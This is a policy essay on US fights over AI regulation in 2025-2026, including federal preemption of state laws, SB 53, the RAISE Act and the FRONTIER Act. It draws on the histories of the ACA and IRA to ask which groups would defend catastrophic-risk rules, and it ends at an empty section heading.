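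A Republican senator could quote the early November remark in support of an off switch, and an AI company could quote the later one against it. The Republican message on the Green New Deal was clearer. Republican lawmakers attacked it for months, and the clarity of that message is partly why their voters turned against it quickly in 2019. A firm statement from Trump in either direction could have a similar effect on their views of AI.

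Republican populists already make an argument much like the bundlers'. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri has said that AI works "against the working man, his liberty and his worth" and serves a rich and powerful elite. Toscano and Stone showed voters that statement without Hawley's name, and 44 per cent agreed. Only 35 per cent agreed with an unnamed quotation from David Sacks about cutting red tape so that American companies could win. Toscano and Stone chose the quotations, and they work with the Institute for Family Studies, which opposes federal preemption. Still, removing the names was sensible because it shows that the argument appeals to people before they know who is making it.

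An experiment that restored the speakers' names for half the respondents would show how much the speaker matters. *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation* (Mitts and Raviv, 2024) describes a related test that varied both the content and the source of messages about racial bias, automation and language models. For a shutdown duty, campaigners would need to compare support for the same rule with no sponsor, a Democratic sponsor, a Republican sponsor and a sponsor from each party. Bergquist's climate experiment suggests that the version with sponsors from both parties would get more support than the Democratic one.

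Some politicians choose labels deliberately. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, called her proposal for federal AI legislation the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, a name that would reassure many Republicans and put off most Democrats whatever the bill required. On the other side, Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez's moratorium bill, which has no Republican cosponsor in the House, also calls for government approval of AI products. If a Republican later proposed such approval on its own, opponents could call it a piece of the Sanders bill.

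## What happened over real bills and elections

Most surveys cover proposals that are not yet contested. Between May 2025 and November 2026, Americans fought over several actual proposals in Congress, state legislatures, a Manhattan primary and dozens of towns. Groups worried about catastrophe, jobs, children and electricity bills often took the same side, but they were much better at stopping measures than at agreeing on one to support.

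### The ban on state AI laws

In May 2025, House Republicans added a ten-year ban on enforcing state and local AI laws to their budget bill. Bullock (2026), a legal researcher who works mainly on serious risks from advanced AI, writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that the clause would have replaced those laws with "essentially nothing". The ban offered its opponents nothing in return, so each group could object for its own reasons.

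The National Consumer Law Center (2025) published a letter from groups that wanted to keep state rules on AI in hiring, housing, health care, policing and lending. Common Sense Media's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate* describes a joint campaign by the children's media group and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the advocacy group Brad Carson heads. Carson's statement named transparency requirements, rules for young people online and protections for artists. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Ten Years of Total Immunity* argued that the ban would even stop lawsuits by people injured or defrauded by an AI system. Several Republican governors wrote to the Senate majority leader on June 27, according to a House Judiciary Committee hearing record.

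Senator Marsha Blackburn negotiated a softer version of the ban with Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who led the push for it. This version would have lasted five years and exempted some laws on child safety and the use of people's likenesses. Blackburn soon withdrew, saying the deal would still let technology companies exploit children, artists and conservatives. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

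That margin exaggerates senators' support for state AI laws. Cruz himself voted to remove the ban once the ban was clearly going to fail. Within months Republicans were trying to attach a similar clause to the annual defense bill. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *280 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA* counted 176 Democrats, 103 Republicans and one independent among the signers of a letter against it. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* reports that Republican leaders then left the clause out.

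These two fights are the best evidence that a broad coalition can add political influence. Safety groups alone could hardly have won over Republican governors and state legislators, and the alliance held together when Blackburn and Cruz offered some of its members an exemption. But the campaign is weak evidence about whether its members would support catastrophic-risk rules, because someone who wanted to protect musicians from AI imitations could oppose the ban without having a view on safety testing.

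### State laws passed by smaller groups

Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, about three months after the Senate vote. The rejected ban would probably have stopped California from enforcing the law. A broad alliance had protected the states' freedom to legislate, but SB 53 had only three sponsoring organisations. The AI company Anthropic endorsed the bill shortly before it passed.

The sponsors made concessions to get this, including dropping independent audits. New York's lawmakers gave up more. The version of the RAISE Act that the Legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. The final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated, removed that bar and cut the maximum fine to $3 million.

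*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, found the same pattern across the states. The bills that would have regulated most heavily failed, while modest ones that mirrored what companies already did became law. Bullock shows how little these modest laws can require. Elon Musk's company xAI complies with California's SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its precautions in cursory terms, and the state has no realistic way to demand the detail that xAI's competitors provide.

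Critics of bundling can point out that both states passed catastrophic-risk rules without attaching them to jobs or the environment. Advocates can answer that sponsors, without a larger movement behind them, got little more than companies were willing to accept. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, partly weakens that answer, because Newsom vetoed it even though the actors' union SAG-AFTRA backed it. One union's endorsement is much less than a mass movement, though. Democrats also controlled both legislatures, so neither law shows what a sponsor would have to give up to win Republican votes.

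California's weak first law did not prevent a stronger one in Illinois, where lawmakers passed a bill in May 2026 requiring the independent audits that California had dropped. Bullock doubts that these audits will be rigorous, because AI companies will choose and pay their own auditors, and the law gives no state agency explicit power to write detailed audit rules. Auditors may compete by being lenient. Still, state requirements were growing, which gave safety groups a reason to protect the states' power to add more.

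### The Great American AI Act

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft that would have turned rules like SB 53's into federal law and, in exchange, barred states for three years from regulating AI model development. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that two more members from each party joined them. Obernolte and Trahan argued that AI policy "can only be built to last if it's written by both parties", according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

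The safety rules went further than any state's. *Frequently Asked Questions* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) lists the main ones. The largest developers would have to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks, report safety incidents, and hire auditors licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small office in the Commerce Department. The auditors would judge whether a company had reduced the risks from cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control to an acceptable level. The Center's budget would rise from $15 million a year to $100 million. The Commerce Department could also set minimum standards for the published plans, which would address the problem with xAI's.

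Bullock calls this the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed, but finds two serious weaknesses. A company might not have to act on its auditor's advice. The whistleblower clause protected only employees who reported a violation of federal law, so it would not cover someone who reported AI work that was dangerous but legal. Trahan's office signalled that it might fix both.

The draft was a policy bundle, with 45 sections that also covered AI lessons in schools, labour market data and computing for researchers. It was therefore something like what advocates of bundling recommend, although most of the additions were studies and training programmes. These additions did not win over the unions that spoke up. Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers and Sara Nelson of the Association of Flight Attendants gave the draft a "hard no", according to Washington Examiner's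 *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026), and called it a giveaway to the AI industry at workers' expense.

Different groups stood to gain and lose different things:

| Group | What the draft offered | What the group feared losing |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety groups | National audits, published safety plans and incident reports | Stronger state safety laws in the next three years |
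| Child safety groups | Nothing specific to children | State laws on chatbots, deepfakes and online design |
| Unions | Research on AI's effects on work | State laws that protect workers |
| Technology companies | Three years without new state rules on development | Trade secrets and private records, through audits |

### How much state law the draft would override

Trahan's office said states would lose little. The draft would keep state laws on the deployment and use of AI, along with general laws on civil rights, workplaces, copyright, privacy and child sexual abuse material. It would override California's requirement that developers summarise their training data and part of the state's law on watermarking AI images. Opponents said states would lose much more. The Tech Oversight Project (2026) had warned in a May letter that preemption could threaten a Massachusetts law against deepfake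 pornography and the "Kids Code" laws that several states had passed.

Bullock thinks the truth depends on how courts would read one phrase. The draft would override laws "specifically regulating" development, and no existing federal law uses that wording. When interpreting similar clauses, courts have often looked at what a state law does in practice. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, for example, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because the ban effectively regulated how slaughterhouses operate, which only federal law could do.

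The same reasoning could affect children's chatbot laws. Idaho's law applies to companies that operate chatbots, but an operator might have to change how the model is trained to comply, and the draft counts that as development. Bullock is unsure whether the draft would override laws like that. He thinks it would almost certainly override parts of a Texas law, including its ban on developing AI with the intention of producing child sexual abuse material. So parents' groups had reason to worry, even though Trahan may have intended a narrower override.

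### What Americans for Responsible Innovation did

ARI began advertising against preemption in Trahan's district that same week, before she released the text. MacKenzie's *ARI Launches Massachusetts Ad Campaign Urging Rep. Trahan to Oppose Preemption* describes two advertisements that asked her constituents to phone her. ARI had also started a petition with the consumer group Public Citizen, the progressive group Demand Progress, Encode and others, and it had more than 4,000 signatures. According to Leicht, the advertisements ignored the draft's safety merits and linked preemption to civil rights violations, murders and school shootings. One ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children.

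Preemption drew opposition from both left and right. Demand Progress organised a letter from more than 130 groups, including the service workers' union SEIU, the Center for Biological Diversity and Common Cause, according to Radio Free's *130 Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026). A Massachusetts Democrat and an Ohio Republican led a letter from legislators in 42 states, according to MacKenzie's *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress*. Chip Roy, a conservative congressman from Texas, called preemption a "non-starter". But the right was divided. Months earlier, Americans for Prosperity (2026) and other free-market groups had urged Congress to adopt temporary preemption.

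Leicht reads the episode as a veto by ARI's partners from the 2025 fight, who would not give up state laws in exchange for narrow safety gains. The timing of the advertisements somewhat supports this reading, since ARI was campaigning before anyone outside the negotiations could assess the final terms.

MacKenzie's *Reps. Trahan, Obernolte Propose Bill to Preempt State AI Laws* quotes ARI's Carson as saying that the draft would turn a floor for state legislation into a federal ceiling. Carson argued that states had acted on technology for two decades while Congress stalled, and that Trahan could pass federal safeguards without overriding state ones. Someone concerned only about catastrophe could accept this argument. Bullock, who focuses on serious risks and praises most of the safety rules, also concluded that the draft would do more harm than good, mainly because it would block the stronger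 state laws he expects between 2027 and 2029.

Brendan Steinhauser's Alliance for Secure AI also liked the audits and opposed the preemption, so ARI could have rejected the draft without its partners telling it to. No public statement shows the partners overruling ARI, and Leicht infers the veto from who the partners were. His criticism of the advertising is harder to answer, because the advertisements did not tell voters that the draft contained safety rules, even though Bullock had told lawmakers which parts to keep.

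### The bill that followed

The draft's sponsors responded to some of the criticism on July 23, 2026, by introducing the FRONTIER Act, a stand-alone bill that kept the rules for frontier developers and left out most of the rest. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as drawn from the broader draft. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the same six sponsors that the draft had, so dropping the school and workforce sections did not drive away any of the original supporters in the House. This is only weak evidence, because the six had already invested in the project, but it suggests that the additions had done little to hold them together.

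Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) also changed its tone. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Carson welcomed the bill's fixes to some critical problems and listed those that remained. Preemption would start at once, although the market for auditors would take years to set up. Preemption would also have no end date, whereas under the draft it would have expired after three years. Careless wording might extend a clause meant for laws on catastrophic risk to laws that protect patients and consumers. Employees would still have no way to report violations, and companies would decide for themselves whether the benefits of releasing a dangerous model outweighed the risks. ARI did credit the bill with a mechanism that would let the government halt a model's deployment.

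Most of these objections concern how well the bill would prevent disasters, and amendments could fix them. A strict partner veto is therefore less likely in ARI's case, because a group that could accept no deal would have little reason to suggest repairs. The objections don't show that the unions would accept a deal. Some of the industry was ready to accept one. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that OpenAI endorsed the bill in September. Still, LegiScan records no action after the House sent the bill to two committees the day it was introduced.

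### Why it is easier to agree on a no

To block a bill, members of an alliance only need to agree that it is worse than the status quo. To pass one, they have to agree on the same text and get it through the House, past the Senate's 60-vote threshold and, usually, past the president, while opponents need to stop it at only one of those points.

A simple scoring example shows how this can divide partners. Suppose a safety group, a parents' group and a union would each lose 2 points from losing state laws. Federal audits would give the safety group 3 points and the others nothing, while the parents' group and the union would each gain 3 points from a federal measure on its own issue.

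| Bill | Safety group | Parents' group | Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on state AI laws, with nothing in return | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Ban on state AI laws, with federal audits | +1 | −2 | −2 |
| Ban and audits, with a child safety rule and a retraining fund | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Federal audits, overriding only state catastrophic-risk laws | +1 | 0 | 0 |

All three groups oppose a ban that offers nothing, as they did in 2025. Adding federal audits to the ban splits them, even though none has changed its mind. If the safety group values the alliance at more than 1 point, because it expects to need the others again, it will oppose that version too. This is Leicht's partner veto, and it can happen without any pressure from the partners.

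A sponsor can repair the alliance in two ways. The first is to add a child safety rule and a retraining fund so that every group gains something, which is the strongest case for a policy bundle. But some people will dislike the additions, and a retraining fund might lose Republican votes that the audits had won. The second is to narrow the ban until it affects only state laws on catastrophic risk, which gives the parents and the union nothing but also leaves them no reason to oppose the bill.

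Bullock recommends the narrower trade, which he calls one-to-one preemption. If sponsors could clearly show that the ban went no further, he expects that most of the AI safety community and several other opponents, including child safety advocates, would support the bill or stay neutral. Leicht describes partners who would never accept a deal, which implies that many of these groups would still oppose it. The FRONTIER Act is the closest thing to a test of this disagreement. ARI has moved in the direction Bullock predicted but has not endorsed the bill.

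The scores also depend on what happens if Congress does nothing. In 2026 the unions and parents' groups could still win state laws, so a federal bill had to offer them more than they could get from the states. If courts or the White House weakened state laws without Congress, those groups would have less to lose from a trade and might accept terms they rejected in June.

### New York's 12th district

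Alex Bores, the state legislator who wrote the RAISE Act, ran for Congress in Manhattan in 2026. Leading the Future, the industry-backed super PAC, had named him its prime target and planned to spend millions against him. AI investors were paying to defeat the author of an AI law, which gave Bores strong material for an anti-corruption campaign. He still lost the Democratic primary in June to Micah Lasher.

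The race is a poor test of the anti-corruption message, however. According to Leicht, Lasher was the favourite from the start, and nobody knows how Bores would have done if neither side had spent anything. He may have gained votes from the attacks and still lost. Both men were Democrats competing for Democratic votes, so the result also can't show whether attacks on the industry's money appeal to Republicans.

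Bores also had wealthy backers with an interest in AI. The Public First network of super PACs supported him, and Leicht puts the money behind the losing campaign at $19 million. Anthropic had funded the safety side's political groups. Voters who see AI money on both sides may find it harder to believe that only one side is trying to buy a seat, even if a candidate argues, perhaps correctly, that safety donors want stricter rules and industry donors want weaker ones.

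Safety groups could still think that the money was well spent. Leicht writes that campaign operatives say they had to stop Leading the Future from gaining the reputation of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, for being able to end a politician's career. A narrow defeat after an expensive fight would frighten other candidates less than an unopposed attack. But Leicht also reports that congressional leaders were encouraging members to take no position on AI, and that some candidates were avoiding the subject. If so, the two sides' spending made politicians less willing to speak for either side.

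The race got national attention for the industry's spending on elections. By Schattschneider's reasoning, that should have helped Bores by drawing more people into the fight, but most of them lived elsewhere and could not vote in a Manhattan primary. Leicht, who calls the primary low-salience, thinks the fight over money made Bores better known but did little to help him win.

### The local votes on data centers

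On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states decided on 41 local measures to restrict data centers, by CNBC's count. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), from the news site Political Wire, reported that they sided against the centers almost everywhere. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

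Few issues in American politics produce such one-sided results in so many places. If towns had voted on data centers along party lines, the results should have been more mixed, unless nearly all the towns leaned the same way. Party loyalty may still have affected the margins. The industry's only win was in one small town in a strongly Republican state, which is weak evidence of a party difference. The results fit the AI Policy Institute's June poll, in which nearly half of Republicans preferred a ban to an unregulated center nearby.

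These voters don't represent the country. Places that put a restriction on the ballot probably had organised opponents and often a proposed project, and towns that wanted the tax revenue had less reason to hold a vote. The ballots also didn't offer the compromise that weakened support for a ban in the June poll, which was to allow a data center with rules for its AI systems and protections for workers.

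Capital B reports that opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution, which are harms to people who live nearby. A town has no say over how a company tests its models, so it could hardly have voted on much else. Voters who fear losing control of AI may well have supported these measures, as may voters who have never thought about that risk, and the vote totals don't show how many of each did.

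The measures did become enforceable restrictions, so a coalition of people with different reasons can sometimes enact a rule as well as block one. This is easier when the rule only prohibits something. Neighbours who object to noise, prices or AI in general can all vote to keep a data center out without deciding what its owner should do to be allowed in. Sanders's moratorium bill would also halt construction, but it sets conditions for lifting the halt, including federal approval of AI products. The neighbours would have to agree on those conditions, which were not on the November ballots.

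## What keeps a law in place after it passes

The towns that voted to restrict data centers in November 2026 now have to keep those restrictions in place while developers return with better offers. A later legislature can repeal any law, cut its budget or rewrite it one clause at a time. But a law can also build support for itself, an effect called policy feedback. The idea goes back to Schattschneider's remark that "a new policy creates a new politics", the starting point of Jacobs and Mettler's *When and How New Policy Creates New Politics*. Policy feedback gives advocates of bundling another argument. A safety rule doesn't pay anyone, but a retraining fund in the same law would give some people benefits they could lose, and they might defend the whole law when opponents attack it.

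### How a law gains defenders

Pierson (1993), in *When Effect Becomes Cause*, identified two ways laws affect later politics. They give people resources and incentives to act, and they give people information and cues about what government does. In the simplest case, a law pays people or grants them a right, and they notice, credit the law, and join groups that defend it. Legislators then expect to lose votes if they repeal it.

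Social Security, the American public pension, went through all these steps. Its monthly payments gave older people money and let them retire, which gave them time for politics. The payments also made them a group that organisations could recruit and politicians could court. Campbell, a political scientist at MIT, found that poorer pensioners were especially active in defending the programme because they depended on it most, although richer people take part more in most of American politics.

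Other benefits win few defenders because people don't notice them. Suzanne Mettler, a political scientist at Cornell, has studied benefits that reach people through the tax code or private companies. A homeowner who deducts mortgage interest gets federal help, as a pensioner does, but is less likely to think of it that way.

Laws can also create opposition to themselves, and *When Policies Undo Themselves* (Jacobs and Weaver, 2014) describes three ways this happens. A law may impose losses that nobody foresaw on groups able to fight back. Politicians may turn voters against it, as voters tend to mind a loss more than they value an equal gain. New alternatives may also make the law look like a poor choice.

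*Reforms at Risk* (Patashnik 2008) studies laws that served the general public and often went against powerful interests. Catastrophic-risk rules resemble these laws, which start without a group like the pensioners to defend them. The main finding is that these laws last best when they change institutions or the way policy is made, according to *How to sustain reforms* (Kelman 2008), a review by an official who had led one of the book's six reforms.

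Two of Patashnik's cases show why some reforms last longer than others. When Congress deregulated air travel, it abolished the board that had set fares, and new airlines grew up that depended on open competition. Restoring regulation would have meant rebuilding the board over the airlines' objections. The 1986 tax reform removed many special deductions in return for lower rates, but the committees that write tax law remained free to add new ones and later did so.

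### The Affordable Care Act

Democrats passed the Affordable Care Act, often called Obamacare, in 2010 without a Republican vote. It paid states to expand Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, subsidised private insurance for others, and barred insurers from refusing people because they were already ill. In its first decade the law withstood more than 70 repeal attempts in Congress and more than 2,000 legal challenges, according to Scheffler (2024).

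Supporters of the Affordable Care Act had expected it to win public support more easily. *Unraveling from Within?* quotes Barack Obama's adviser David Axelrod, who said in 2010 that Americans would be "very, very happy" with the law once they knew it. But *5 Charts About Public Opinion on the Affordable Care Act* (2024), from the health policy research organisation KFF, shows that opinion turned clearly in the law's favour only after Republicans, who then held the White House and both chambers of Congress, tried to repeal it in 2017.

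Sances and Clinton estimated how much the benefits themselves had contributed to support for the ACA. Using nearly 300,000 survey responses, they compared how opinion changed in states that expanded Medicaid and states that refused. Expansion made people 1.5 percentage points more positive about the ACA and 2.2 points less likely to support repeal. The effect was much the same in both parties. It was stronger among people likely to gain coverage, and after the 2016 election made repeal a real possibility. Mettler, Jacobs and Zhu offer an explanation for the timing in *Policy Threat, Partisanship, and the Case of the Affordable Care Act*. They argue that a threat raises an issue's salience and makes people think about what they could lose.

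Modest pressures could have mattered to the survival of the Affordable Care Act, because the Senate rejected repeal in July 2017 by only 51 votes to 49, though a two-point shift rarely saves a law. The Russell Sage Foundation describes the emotional phone calls and rallies that members of Congress faced, and a forecast that the Republican bill would leave 22 million more people uninsured.

Hospitals and state governments had their own reasons to resist repeal. By then, according to Sommers and Epstein in *Red-State Medicaid Expansions*, 12 million people had gained Medicaid coverage and hospitals' costs for treating patients who could not pay had fallen by $10 billion. The federal government paid most of the cost of the expansion, so a governor who backed repeal would have had to find the money elsewhere or drop people from the programme. In a poll reported by PBS, 87 per cent of residents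 in the 16 expansion states with Republican governors wanted the extra funding to continue. Campbell reviewed research on Medicaid since 2010 and judged that its effects were strongest on officials and organisations and modest on ordinary people's politics.

The Affordable Care Act has survived organised opposition and a change of party in power, though the parties still disagree about it. In March 2026, 90 per cent of Democrats but only 32 per cent of Republicans viewed it favourably, according to KFF's *After 16 Years, Partisans Still View the Affordable Care Act Very Differently* (2026). A law can therefore last even while issue polarisation remains very high.

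People can also forget what a law does for them. Seven in ten adults knew in June 2010 that the ACA stopped insurers from refusing people over their medical history. By February 2024 only 39 per cent did, though two-thirds thought it very important to keep the protection, according to the earlier KFF report. Awareness of a rule about AI testing could fade much faster, because it affects people less directly than a rule about their own health insurance.

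### The Inflation Reduction Act

Democrats also passed the Inflation Reduction Act (IRA) alone in 2022. The law put benefits first in its climate measures, as Bergquist and colleagues' experiment had suggested, and bundled those measures with help for workers. It created or expanded 20 energy tax credits, with larger credits for companies that trained apprentices or built in places that had depended on fossil fuels.

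Most of the money also went to districts represented by Republicans, where the law's supporters most needed allies. By June 2025, these districts had received 62 per cent of the clean energy projects announced since the law passed, 72 per cent of the jobs and 81 per cent of the investment, according to E2, a business group that supports clean energy.

Republicans in Congress noticed this but did not act on it. In March 2025, 21 House Republicans wrote to defend the credits, and 14 of them repeated their support in May. The House then voted 215 to 214 for a budget bill that cut the credits back, and none of the 14 voted no, according to Inside Climate News' *House Republicans Have Passed a Bill to Gut the IRA*. One missed the vote, and on paper any of the other 13 could have defeated the bill by switching sides. They included Buddy Carter of Georgia, whose district had seven projects and 4,462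 jobs linked to the law.

Legislators could vote that way partly because few voters connected the factories to the law. Alexander Gazmararian, Nathan Jensen and Dustin Tingley surveyed more than 5,000 Americans in 2024 and linked their answers to the locations of clean energy projects. People who lived closer were more likely to have noticed a project but no more likely to credit Joe Biden. Gazmararian describes the projects as "visible, but they're not traceable" in the University of Michigan's *Voters credit governors—not Biden White House—for clean energy projects* (2026). Of all respondents, 49 per cent thought their governor was at least partly responsible and 41 per cent thought Biden was, DeSmith reports in *For policymakers, standing behind the curtain comes with risks*. Democrats also credited governors slightly more often than Biden, by 55 per cent to 53.

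Governors kept talking about the projects long after Biden had mostly stopped. They could also fairly claim credit, since states offered companies their own incentives. In Heatmap's *A New Theory About Why Biden's Big Climate Law Failed*, Gazmararian recalls asking a politician in Weirton, West Virginia, who was responsible for the town's new battery plant. The politician laughed and named Baby Dog, the governor's bulldog, which attended ribbon-cuttings.

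Parrish Bergquist and Michael Shepherd, who had helped make the case for bundling, reached a similar result. They compared counties that received clean-energy factories with similar counties that did not, and found no gain for Kamala Harris in the 2024 presidential vote. The Kleinman Center's *Breaking Down or Charging Up?* also reports their interviews around two battery plants, in Michigan and Kentucky. Local leaders had worked hard to attract the plants and welcomed the jobs, but they defended funding for "this project" rather than for clean energy in general. When told that Congress might withdraw the incentives, they said the money they needed was already in place. In December 2025 Ford announced plans to move both plants away from electric vehicles and lay off many of the Kentucky workers.

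Opponents did better at the polls than supporters. In Marshall, Michigan, three challengers who campaigned on the plant's unwanted effects defeated incumbent township officials in 2024. Residents who disliked the plant already voted there, whereas most of its future workers had yet to move in or get hired.

### Evidence that the credits did change some minds

Unlike some studies of the IRA, *Green Subsidies and Local Transitions* (Balkir 2026) found gains in public support for renewable energy policy. It compared counties that relied on fossil fuel jobs and qualified for larger renewable energy credits with similar counties that did not qualify because of a small difference in unemployment. The qualifying counties built 33 per cent more renewable energy capacity, and support for state rules requiring a minimum share of renewable power rose by 5 percentage points more there than in the comparison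 group. Among Republicans who described their party attachment as not strong, the rise was 10.5 points, from about 50 per cent.

This shows that local benefits can win over moderates in the other party within about a year. It is consistent with the other studies, because people can come to like wind farms without crediting the president or changing their vote.

The rise was also narrow, as the same counties became no more supportive of limits on carbon emissions or stricter enforcement of clean air and water rules. If a nearby wind farm does not make people more supportive of cutting carbon, a retraining course is unlikely to make them more supportive of testing AI models for weapons knowledge.

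### Losing something already in hand

Gazmararian attributes the difference in how the two laws fared to how directly people received the benefits. Someone who chose an insurance plan on a government website, or got cover despite an illness, could easily connect that cover to the ACA. A battery factory employee had to know that the employer had received a tax credit, and which law had provided it, to make a similar connection.

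Directness can't be the whole explanation. About 488,000 people claimed the IRA's credit for new electric cars in 2023, saving $6,709 each on average, and Congress abolished that credit too. I think the better explanation is that repeal took nothing from people who had already claimed it. Someone who bought a car in 2023 kept the money, and the people who would have claimed the credit in 2027 didn't yet know they would. Wind and solar farms that began construction before 2025 likewise kept their older credits. Repealing the ACA's Medicaid expansion, by contrast, would have taken insurance from people who were using it.

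More time probably would not have helped the IRA. The ACA had been law for seven years when the repeal vote came, but its main coverage began only in 2014, so people had had about three years to get used to it. They had almost as long to get used to the IRA's credits. Bergquist and Shepherd also doubt that an earlier start would have helped, because states had been trying to attract factories to those sites for decades and local people saw the federal money as a bonus.

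The repeal bills also differed in how much else they contained. In 2017 the Senate voted on health insurance, and the public knew it. In 2025 the energy cuts were a small part of a bill that also contained the president's tax cuts, changes to Medicaid and money for border security, and members of both parties treated the energy cuts as an afterthought in the House debate. Opponents of a law can use bundling too. A Republican who wanted to save a factory from the energy cuts had to vote against everything else the party had promised.

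The comparison should not carry too much weight, because both outcomes were close. The result could have been reversed if one senator had voted differently in 2017, when the vice president was ready to break a tie in favour of repeal, or if one House member had done so in 2025.

### Keeping one piece and cutting another

The Affordable Care Act (ACA) and the Inflation Reduction Act (IRA) each survived in part. The table draws on two reviews by the Congressional Research Service, which works for Congress: *Legislative Actions to Modify the Affordable Care Act in the 111th-115th Congresses* (2018) and *IRA Tax Credit Repeal in the FY2025 Reconciliation Law* (2025). It also uses the second review's companion on cars, homes and fuels. Its information on the ACA's taxes comes from HealthExec's *Spending bill guts ACA taxes, medical device tax*.

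| Law | Provision | Who would feel its loss | What Congress did |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACA | Ban on refusing insurance to people who are ill | Anyone with a medical condition | Kept it |
| ACA | Penalty for going without insurance | Insurers, and people whose premiums rose | Ended it from 2019 |
| ACA | Expert board to hold down Medicare costs | Almost nobody | Repealed it in 2018 |
| ACA | Taxes on insurers, medical devices and costly workplace plans | The Treasury | Repealed them in 2019 |
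| IRA | Credits for new wind and solar farms | Companies planning projects | Cut them short |
| IRA | Credit for existing nuclear plants | Plant owners | Kept it, with limits on foreign ties |
| IRA | Credits for electric cars | Future buyers | Ended them in September 2025 |
| IRA | Credit for making clean energy parts | Factories already operating | Cut its expected value by about half |
| IRA | Credit for clean fuels | Fuel producers and farmers | Extended it by two years |

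Congress repealed three ACA taxes that were meant to help pay for the law's coverage, giving up about $373 billion in revenue, but left the coverage alone. It also removed the penalty for going uninsured while keeping the ban on refusing to insure people who were ill. The law's designers had regarded the two as a pair, because without the penalty healthy people could wait until they fell ill to buy insurance. So the popularity of some ACA provisions protected those provisions but not the ones meant to support them.

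An energy source's reputation with each party mattered as well as material interest. Gazmararian notes that the sources whose credits survived, such as nuclear and geothermal, already had supporters in both parties. CFR's *Congress's "One Big Beautiful Bill" Will Shrink Renewable Energy Investments* (2025) adds that the administration preferred power plants that run around the clock, and that geothermal drilling shares technology with the oil and gas industry.

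A temporary law can end without a vote to repeal it. Congress temporarily raised the ACA's insurance subsidies and then let the increase lapse. Most Republicans thought this was right, but 89 per cent of Democrats and 72 per cent of independents told KFF (2026) that it was wrong. Supporters then needed a majority in Congress to restore the increase, whereas opponents would have needed one to repeal it if it had been permanent.

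### Who would defend a catastrophic-risk rule

The Medicare board was the closest thing in the ACA to an AI safety regulator. It was a body of experts with a duty to prevent a long-term problem, and its decisions would have imposed costs on hospitals and drug companies. Six laws took back some of its money before Congress abolished it. It never had a member, so no patient could point to anything it had done.

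Financial regulation shows how such a rule can weaken after it starts working. Patashnik and Zelizer discuss the ACA alongside Dodd-Frank, the 2010 law that tightened supervision of banks in response to the financial crisis. In 2018, ten years after the crisis, Congress voted with support from both parties to raise the size at which banks automatically faced the strictest federal supervision from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion, failed in March 2023. Its managers made serious mistakes of their own, but the 2018 change fits the problem that preventive rules face, since a few dozen banks knew exactly what they would gain from it and hardly anyone else was paying attention.

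The survival of a catastrophic-risk rule will therefore probably depend more on organisations than on grateful voters. Independent auditors are the most obvious candidates. Every firm that trains staff for the audits Illinois requires will have a reason to oppose repeal. But AI companies will choose and pay the auditors, who would therefore have a reason to defend the audit requirement but not necessarily strict audits. A licence that a public body can withdraw, as in the Great American AI Act draft, would give them some reason to protect their reputation for rigour.

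State agencies can be more independent. Because developers pay for New York's new office, closing it would save the state no money, and the office is less exposed to the yearly cuts that weakened the Medicare board. Opposition from state officials also helped remove the ban on state AI laws from the 2025 budget bill that cut the clean energy credits. The credits were easier to attack partly because cutting them saved the Treasury a lot of money, whereas cancelling a duty to report incidents would save almost nothing.

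Whistleblower protection is the provision most like the ACA's ban on insurers refusing people who are ill, because it gives a right to individuals who can say what losing it would mean. Only a few thousand people work on the most advanced models, too few to form a voting bloc. They help keep the law in place more through Pierson's other mechanism, information. An employee who reports a near miss gives the public evidence that the danger was real, which confidential incident reports do not.

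Insurers could become defenders of AI safety laws, but current laws give them little reason to. SB 53 doesn't require developers to carry insurance, and insurers can't use its confidential incident reports to set prices. If a law required coverage and let insurers see the reports, they would want developers to keep testing, since testing would reduce claims. This would work best for accidents costing millions or a few billion dollars, because no insurer could pay for the extinction-level disasters that some people fear.

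AI companies may defend some rules once they have paid to comply. Robinson Meyer, Heatmap's executive editor, describes a precedent in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. American chemical companies came to support it when they realised they could sell the replacements. An AI company that already employs a large safety team may want its rivals to bear the same expense, and its compliance staff would argue for this inside the company. But a company has no reason to defend a rule that would stop it from releasing its own best model, and when OpenAI endorsed the FRONTIER Act, it backed a version that would also override state laws.

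A shutdown duty is more vulnerable than a reporting duty to the self-undermining effects that Jacobs and Weaver describe. Suppose a regulator ordered a company to switch off a model that millions of people used at work, and the danger turned out to be small. Users would have lost something they relied on, politicians could promise that it would never happen again, and the industry could offer voluntary testing as an alternative. The law would be at greatest risk soon after its first use, even if the regulator had decided sensibly on the evidence.

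### What a jobs fund would protect

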